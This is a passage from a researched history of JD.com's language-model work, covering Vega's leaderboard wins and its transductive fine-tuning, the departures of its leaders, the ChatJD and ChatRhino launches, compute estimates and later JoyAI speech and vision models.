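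On 1 January 2022 Vega v1 was first on GLUE with 91.3, ahead of Microsoft's Turing NLR v5 at 91.2. Zhong and colleagues say it was the first model to beat humans on two of the tests, film reviews and WNLI. On film reviews it scored 97.9% to the human 97.8%, a difference of about two sentences. On WNLI it scored 97.9% to the human 95.9%, but the claim to be first appears to be wrong, because the same table lists another entry, DeBERT + CLEVER, at 96.6%, also above the human score. JD.com's press release by Yan (2022) nonetheless announced that Vega v1 had "exceeded the human mind for the first time" on these tests.

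Although WNLI is a small test, it decided first place. Vega v1 answered 143 of the 146 items correctly, and Turing NLR v5 answered 140. Turing NLR v5 was ahead on the other eight tests, averaging about 90.6 to Vega v1's 90.4. With two more mistakes on WNLI, the Academy would have lost first place.

The WNLI score also came from an unusual procedure, transductive fine-tuning. The team first fine-tuned the model on WNLI's training examples. They then had it answer the test items, and trained it further on both the training examples and its own answers, which they treated as correct. They repeated these last two steps until the results stabilized. For the test of grammatical sentences, they used a related method that added outside examples and ended with the same loop.

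Training on the unlabelled test items lets the model adapt to their style and vocabulary, although it never sees the answers, which GLUE keeps private. A normal test score estimates how a finished model will do on new sentences, whereas a transductive score measures how well it does after training on the test questions. That preparation is usually impossible in practice, for example when the input is a customer's next message. Zhong and colleagues note that the practice is common in machine-translation contests, but Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE forbids developers to use the unlabelled test items "in any way". That rule doesn't settle whether the GLUE entry was legitimate, but it shows that Wang and colleagues thought such use would make the comparison unfair.

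### Vega v2

For SuperGLUE, the Academy built a model with 6 billion parameters and went back to masked language modelling. Zhong and colleagues explain in their v1 report, which they finished after the v2 report, that detecting shuffled and replaced words became unstable at the larger size. They recommend it only for models below 5 billion parameters but give no measurements of the instability.

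The new idea was to choose the hidden words more carefully. Random masking often hides words that are easy to guess, so the model learns little from them. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*, first trained Vega v2 with random masking for a million steps. Then they ran it over the training text again to find the words it still got wrong. In the sentence "Thomas Edison was an American inventor and businessman", the model gave "American" a probability of only 0.40, against 0.44 for "excellent", which fits the grammar but leaves out Edison's nationality. In a second phase of 50,000 steps, the team hid these words on purpose.

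They also softened the target, because a gap can have more than one reasonable filler. The new target was

$$\tilde{y}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,r$$

where $y$ gives all the probability to the original word, $r$ is the model's own prediction when it can see the full sentence, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. With the probabilities from the Edison example, the target becomes 0.70 for "American" and 0.22 for "excellent". The model therefore learns the fact without learning that "excellent" is impossible. Zhong and colleagues call this self-evolution learning and give it much of the credit for the result. But they didn't compare Vega v2 with a version trained without it, so its contribution is unclear.

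Some SuperGLUE tests have very few training examples. CB, which is about what a speaker is committed to believing, has 250. Adjusting 6 billion parameters on so little data can lead a model to memorise it. For three such tests, the team kept the model fixed and trained only a prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors that the model processes together with the text. The result depends heavily on the prompt's starting values, so the team borrowed prompts learned for related tests. They compared the prompts from different tests to estimate how similar the tests were, and found, for example, that the pronoun test was a good source for CB. The model with the borrowed prompt then served as a teacher. The team trained a new prompt on both the right answers and the teacher's probabilities, giving the teacher more weight when the two tests were more alike.

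Vega v2 ranked first on SuperGLUE on 8 October 2022 with a score of 91.3, just ahead of Google's ST-MoE-32B at 91.2. It was best or joint best on four of the eight tests. It also beat Google's PaLM, which scored 90.4 with 540 billion parameters, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that making models ever larger might not be cost-effective. That is reasonable advice for a company that wants to classify text, but a much weaker general argument against large models, because PaLM could also write, which SuperGLUE did not test.

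Vega v2's lead over ST-MoE-32B was as fragile as v1's. Vega v2 got 144 of 146 pronoun items right and ST-MoE-32B got 141. Without that test, ST-MoE-32B would have been first. People still did better than Vega v2 on pronouns, with a perfect score, and on telling apart the senses of a word (80.0% to 77.4%). Zhong and colleagues again used transductive fine-tuning, this time for the tests with more training data, but they describe its input only as a "downstream seed". If that input included test items, the entry broke SuperGLUE's rules.

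The Academy also used the Vega name for a translation system. *Vega-MT*, by Zan, Peng and colleagues, describes the Academy's entry in a 2022 translation contest. The team extended training from both directions of one language pair to all the languages they entered. The Academy therefore had experience with models that generate text, which the two leaderboard models could not do.

### Size and computing power

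*JD.com Introduces ChatRhino* (Wang and Yang, 2023) called K-PLUG a "billion-parameter model" and Vega a "10-billion-parameter model". These labels can be checked against the models' published dimensions. If each token's vector has $d$ numbers, a standard encoder layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, with $4d^2$ for attention and $8d^2$ for the network that follows it. A decoder layer has about $16d^2$ because it also needs attention to the encoder's output.

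| Model | Layers | Width $d$ | Size from layers | Stated size | Main training phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-PLUG | 6 + 6 | 768 | 0.1 billion | None | 4 V100 chips, 10 days |
| Vega v1 | 48 | 1,536 | 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 320 A100 chips, about 20 days |
| Vega v2 | 24 | 4,096 | 4.8 billion | 6 billion | 320 A100 chips, 30 days |

The calculation leaves out the vocabulary and any parameters the Vega models may use to represent the distance between words. These could account for most of the missing 1.2 billion in v2. v2's label is then a fair rounding to the nearest power of ten, as Chinese terms for model sizes often are.

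The label of one billion parameters for K-PLUG is about ten times too high for the published model. JD.com used K-PLUG in its shop and may have built a larger version for it, but neither Wang and Yang nor He's account in Finet describes one, so it is safer to treat K-PLUG as a model of 0.1 billion parameters, about the size of the smaller version of BERT. The progression from one billion to ten billion and then a hundred billion for ChatRhino overstates the size of the model JD.com started with.

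The models differ even more in the computation used to train them than in size. K-PLUG's training took 40 chip-days, while the main phase took 6,400 for Vega v1 and 9,600 for v2. An A100 can also do about two and a half times as many of the relevant operations per second as the older V100, so v2's main phase used up to 600 times as much computation as K-PLUG's training. The Vega models' second phases added to this. At the speed of the first phase, v2's extra 50,000 steps would have taken about a day and a half. Even this was modest by later standards. In September 2026, JD Cloud announced a plan for a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, according to TechNode (2026).

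JD.com set up a cluster called Tianqin α in Chongqing in 2021. Wang and Yang describe it as China's first large cluster with the SuperPOD architecture, NVIDIA's design for linking many of its DGX servers into one machine. They say it made models run 6.2 times faster and cut the cost of running them by 90%, but don't say compared with what.

The Academy probably trained Vega on JD.com's SuperPOD cluster. Both Vega models ran on 40 DGX servers with eight A100 chips each, the kind of hardware used in a SuperPOD, and the first appeared within months of the cluster's opening. NVIDIA's *Natural Language Understanding in Practice* also names JD.com as a SuperPOD user working on "super deep learning", one of the Academy's research fields. This evidence is circumstantial, because Zhong and colleagues thank an Academy colleague for keeping the computing platform stable but don't name the cluster, and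 Wang and Yang don't connect the cluster with Vega.

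## Departures and the move to ChatRhino, 2021–2023

By the time JD.com presented ChatRhino on 13 July 2023, Zhou Bowen had left the company and Tao Dacheng no longer ran the Academy. He Xiaodong, Zhou's former deputy, now directed the Academy and set out JD.com's plans for the model.

### Zhou, Tao and Bo leave

Zhou left in November 2021, a little over four years after he joined. His Tsinghua University page gives the date as 1 November, but it lists every job as starting and ending on the first of a month, so only the month is reliable. Pandaily's *JD.com* repeated a report by the news outlet 36Kr that he planned to start an AI company, the only known reason for his departure. The timing suggests that the merger that formed JD Technology also played a part. Seven months earlier, it had left him with a division instead of one of JD.com's core businesses, though neither he nor JD.com seems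 to have linked the two events.

He founded the company, Frontis, in December 2021. Xu (2022) reported on 30 May, in *Former Head of JD.Com's AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University*, that Tsinghua had since made him a tenured professor of electronic engineering. Since April 2024 he has been director and chief scientist of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a large state-backed institute. He is also vice-chairman of the AI standards committee at the industry ministry, which oversees CAICT.

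Tao's departure is harder to date. On 24 November 2022 he gave an online lecture on ViTAE, and Peking University's *The 4th session of the Forum on Frontiers of Intelligent Science* (2022) still calls him the Academy's dean. He Xiaodong was dean by July 2023. JD.com doesn't appear to have announced or explained the change. It may have come late in that period, because JD.com described He Xiaodong only as a vice president and a specialist in conversational AI when it promoted ChatJD in February 2023. But companies often leave out a second title, so this is weak evidence.

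Tao is now a Distinguished University Professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to the university's *Meet Our People*. Yuxuan Du, first author of the Academy's paper on what quantum circuits can express, is an assistant professor there.

Bo Liefeng, who had run the separate AI lab at JD.com's finance arm, went to Alibaba's Damo Academy, probably in September 2022. Qu reported in *Alibaba hires two Chinese AI scientists* that Bo's new lab was to work on mobile computing devices such as extended-reality glasses. Tao Mei, who had run the computer vision lab in Zhou's unit, founded the image-generation company HiDream.ai in 2023.

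Zhou's later work deals much more directly with advanced AI than his 2019 principles. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), he and three co-authors plot capability against safety and propose that the two advance together along a 45-degree line. They describe three layers of safeguards: training a model to approximately match human values, letting people intervene in its decisions, and having the model reflect on its own reasoning. Safety and capability have no common scale, so the "law" is best read as a call for balance. Nanyang Technological University describes Tao's field more generally, as the application of statistics and mathematics to AI.

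### ChatJD

JD Cloud announced ChatJD, JD.com's answer to ChatGPT, on Friday, 10 February 2023, three days after Baidu announced Ernie Bot and two days after Alibaba confirmed that it was testing a similar tool, according to Fan (2023) in *Tech giants announce plans for AI ChatGPT products*.

Fan wrote that JD Cloud "will launch" ChatJD. Five days later, JD Cloud announced that it had "launched" the product, according to *JD.Com to Release New Generation of ChatJD in 2023, VP Says* (Lu, 2023). But the same article also reports JD Cloud as saying that Yanxi, its conversational AI platform, "will launch" ChatJD. The future tense fits better because ChatJD was a plan, though one based on customer-service tools already in use. JD.com mostly described what it was going to build, including a model that it estimated would have hundreds of billions of parameters.

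JD.com's "125" plan was named for its one platform, two fields and five applications. The platform was for dialogue between people and machines, and the fields were retail and finance. Three of the applications were analytical: working out what a user wants, extracting information from a text, and judging whether its tone is favourable. An encoder-only model like Vega can do all three. The other two, writing content and holding a conversation, had made ChatGPT popular and need a model that generates text.

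JD Cloud argued that ChatGPT lacked knowledge of particular industries, which made it less reliable and accurate for business use. He Xiaodong, however, thought ChatGPT's impact might rival the iPhone's, and saw its training method as a correction to the field's obsession with parameter counts and unsupervised learning. The Academy had drawn a similar conclusion from Vega v2's narrow win over much larger models. JD.com nevertheless planned a model more than ten times the size of Vega v2.

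On 8 April, He said that a new generation of ChatJD would arrive that year and cover text, voice, dialogue and "digital humans", the animated presenters used in online selling. ChatRhino was probably this new generation under another name, since it used the Yanxi brand in Chinese and its stated size matched the February plan.

### ChatRhino

Wang and Yang give ChatRhino's size as 100 billion parameters and its training data as 70% general and 30% from JD.com's own supply chain. Neither figure is very exact. Finet (財華香港網) calls ChatRhino a 千億級 model, meaning that its size is on the order of 100 billion parameters. The "hundreds of billions" in the ChatJD announcement may well translate the same phrase. JD.com didn't explain whether the 30% was a share of the text it had collected or of the text the model learned from. The two can differ greatly because developers often repeat a small but valuable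 source several times during training.

The training also used tens of thousands of hours of data from real settings, with background noise and regional dialects. JD.com's developers turned ordinary sentences into noisy or dialect versions so that the model would handle such input better. Li and colleagues had recommended the same kind of preparation for self-driving cars in a 2021 survey. The technique was already common in speech recognition, so its use doesn't show that the survey influenced ChatRhino.

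He said JD.com had built the model from practice in its own businesses, would improve it in more complex industrial settings by the end of 2023, and would open it fully to commercial customers in early 2024. According to TechNode, he said JD.com's model came later than its rivals' because the company preferred specialised models for particular industries to a general-purpose one. This can only be part of the reason. JD.com had announced ChatJD within days of similar announcements by Baidu and Alibaba. Baidu then released Ernie Bot on 16 March, and Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen for testing on 7 April. JD.com had also called ChatJD an industrial version of ChatGPT, which it had little reason to do if it simply wanted a different product.

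JD.com's chief executive, Sandy Xu, said that ChatRhino already helped with customer service, programming and product recommendations inside the company. At the launch, JD.com demonstrated how to adapt a general model to health care. It said that one or two engineers could now do this in minutes, a job that had once taken more than ten scientists a week. Another tool reduced the steps needed to create a financial marketing campaign from over 2,000 to fewer than 50. Wang and Yang don't explain how JD.com measured any of this, and they report no score for ChatRhino on a public test. JD.com promoted ChatRhino almost entirely with examples of use, whereas it had promoted Vega with leaderboard results.

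Xu named trustworthiness as one of six aims for JD.com's models, along with cost, efficiency, user experience, inclusiveness and breakthroughs. In the launch announcement, JD.com promised secure use on a client's own machines as well as in the cloud. The announcement included no results on bias or factual errors, and no account of how JD.com kept personal details out of the training text. The last omission matters because Li and colleagues had warned that large pretrained models could repeat private information, and JD.com's own data included records of dealings with customers.

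### What carried over

Finet reported that he told the press ChatRhino grew out of the language-model work JD.com began in 2020, first through K-PLUG and then through Vega, which was meant to cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

JD.com very likely learned something from each project and used it in the next, but the published designs give little evidence that each model was technically based on the last.

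Xiaodong He is the best-documented link between the earlier research and ChatRhino. Kidron's 2021 profile lists him as deputy managing director of JD AI Research, and he had co-written the papers on K-PLUG and the JDDC customer-service conversations. By July 2023 he led both the Academy and JD Technology's Intelligent Services and Products Division, so he was responsible for both the research and the products that would use it. There is much less evidence about the people who worked under him. Wang and Yang mention no technical report or list of authors for ChatRhino, so it is unclear from their account whether anyone from the Vega team worked on it. Some of that team had been student interns, who may have left well before.

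The Vega models were a poor starting point for ChatRhino. A model with 100 billion parameters has larger layers, or more of them, than one with 6 billion, so developers can't simply copy the old parameters and continue training. Methods for enlarging a trained network work best when the two networks have similar designs and tasks. Vega v2 was an encoder-only model trained on English, while ChatRhino had to generate text, and most of JD.com's customers write in Chinese. K-PLUG was closer to ChatRhino because it generated Chinese text, but it had about a thousandth of the parameters.

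Experience with training was probably more useful. The Vega team knew which method became unstable in larger models and how to keep 320 chips running for a month. A new team that learned this could avoid some expensive failures, even if it reused none of the code.

The data more plausibly carried over. K-PLUG was trained on JD.com's product descriptions, and the 2019 conversation dataset had 289 labels for customer intents. For ChatJD, JD.com claimed more than 3,000 such intents and 30 million question-and-answer pairs, covering over 10 million products. This looks like the same kind of work on a larger scale.

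But the older collections could have supplied only a small part of ChatRhino's data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. If JD.com used as many, the 30% that was supply-chain data would be 90 billion tokens. K-PLUG's descriptions contained about 10 billion characters, so even if each character counted as a token, they would make up only about a ninth of that data. JD.com would have needed much more material, such as the tens of billions of interactions it said its businesses recorded every year.

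The same assumption gives a rough idea of the computing power. Training a model of $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C\approx 6ND=6\times10^{11}\times(3\times10^{11})=1.8\times10^{23}$$

operations. An A100 chip that runs at 40% of its peak speed does about $1.25\times10^{14}$ a second, so the job would take nearly 17,000 chip-days. That is less than twice the 9,600 for Vega v2's main training phase, and the same 320 chips could finish it in about 52 days. JD.com could therefore have trained a model of ChatRhino's size on hardware like that used for Vega. It would have been much harder with the two trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 2, released the same month, because the job would then have taken almost a year. Wang and Yang call the Tianqin α cluster indispensable to JD.com's computing but don't connect it with ChatRhino's training.

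JD.com's products show the most continuity. JD.com had developed Yanxi from an early customer-service chatbot into an established platform before giving the model the same name. The platform answered calls to a government hotline in the city of Datong, created a case for each complaint and phoned residents afterwards. At nine every morning, it also phoned nearly 5,000 elderly people who lived alone in Tianjin to check on them. JD.com could use ChatRhino to improve services like these without having to find new customers.

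Finet reports that Vega also served JD Logistics' supply-chain data platform. The platform was probably Jinghui, whose version 3.0 JD.com launched with ChatRhino in July 2023 to help with sales forecasts and stock levels. The published Vega models were trained on English text, so JD.com may have built a Chinese version that it never described, or used the name Vega for a wider set of tools.

K-PLUG's commercial record is also a little uncertain. According to Finet, it wrote product descriptions of various lengths in more than 2,000 categories. But in February 2023 JD.com had credited the same number of categories to its work on text generation since 2019, which began before K-PLUG. The published model was trained on only 40 categories, though these may have been broad ones that JD.com divides further. K-PLUG may have taken over an existing service or been one of several models behind it.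 Finet also says that K-PLUG's copy suited merchants clearly better than ChatGPT's, which is plausible for a model trained on this sort of text, but it cites no test.

### The Academy since 2023

At the ChatRhino launch, he named humanoid robots as a main direction for the Academy, and a recorded video showed a robotic arm pouring him a glass of water at his request. The Academy kept up this interest. JD.com's white paper on AI toys identifies Dai Wenjun as the Academy's head of embodied AI, or AI that acts through a physical body.

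In August 2025 the Academy reportedly hired Yan Zhijie, a former head of the speech team for Alibaba's Tongyi models, to run its speech lab under He. *Yan Zhijie, former head of Alibaba Tongyi Voice, joined JD Exploration Research* (Z Finance, 2025) relies on unnamed sources, and JD.com doesn't seem to have confirmed the move.

That December the speech lab published *JoyVoice* (2025), which describes a model for generating conversations. Yu, Wang and colleagues, including He but not Yan, combined a language model that turns a script into a series of sound units with a second network that turns these into audio. Developers often train two such networks separately, so the second can't correct the first, but Yu and colleagues trained them together. The system can produce up to five minutes of conversation with up to eight voices copied from short recordings, though its quality drops with more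 than four. When a speech recogniser transcribed its Chinese, 0.97% of the characters were wrong, against 1.26% for recordings of people. This mainly shows that the speech is clear, since recognisers can transcribe steady, careful speech more accurately than natural speech.

*JoyVoice* lists unfinished training and the lack of music among its limitations, but not the risk of impersonation. This omission is surprising because fraudsters could use a program that copies a voice from a short recording, and the institute had helped write a white paper on trustworthy AI.

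The next version replaced the sound units with continuous values, which keep more of the detail in a voice. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, reports an average error rate of 2.51%, against 2.95% for the best competing system, but the competitor copied voices more closely, with a similarity score of 79.2 to JoyAI-Voice's 74.8. JD.com built both of its models on Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly available language models, so it did not have to train a small text model first. These speech models are therefore not based on K-PLUG, Vega or ChatRhino.

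They were part of JD.com's wider JoyAI range of models. The company had released seven base models in 2026 by July, according to 钛媒体's *京东系统披露JoyAI模型矩阵，开源人类视角数据集*, and the range covered speech, images, video and robots. One of them, JoyAI-VL-Interaction, has 8 billion parameters and processes a continuous video feed. It determines when to speak, and passes harder questions to a second system so that it can keep processing the video. JD.com built it into glasses for blind and partially sighted people, who need to be warned about a reversing car without hearing a description of everything on the street.

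新智元's *重磅！力压Gemini，中国开源全新交互AI模型* (2026) connects this work with the Academy and quotes its deputy director, Duan Nan, on the results. In 58 blind comparisons by human judges, the model beat the video assistant of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, 77.6% of the time (45 wins) and Google's Gemini 87.9% of the time (51 wins). Margins this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test was small and the figures come from JD.com.

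It is unclear who led the Academy in late 2026. Z Finance names He as the Academy's head in August 2025, and Duan was deputy director in September 2026. In October 2026, *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* appeared under the name "Joy Future Academy". Its contributors include Duan but not He or Yan. "Joy Future Academy" may be a new English name for the same institute, since Duan was deputy director there only weeks earlier.
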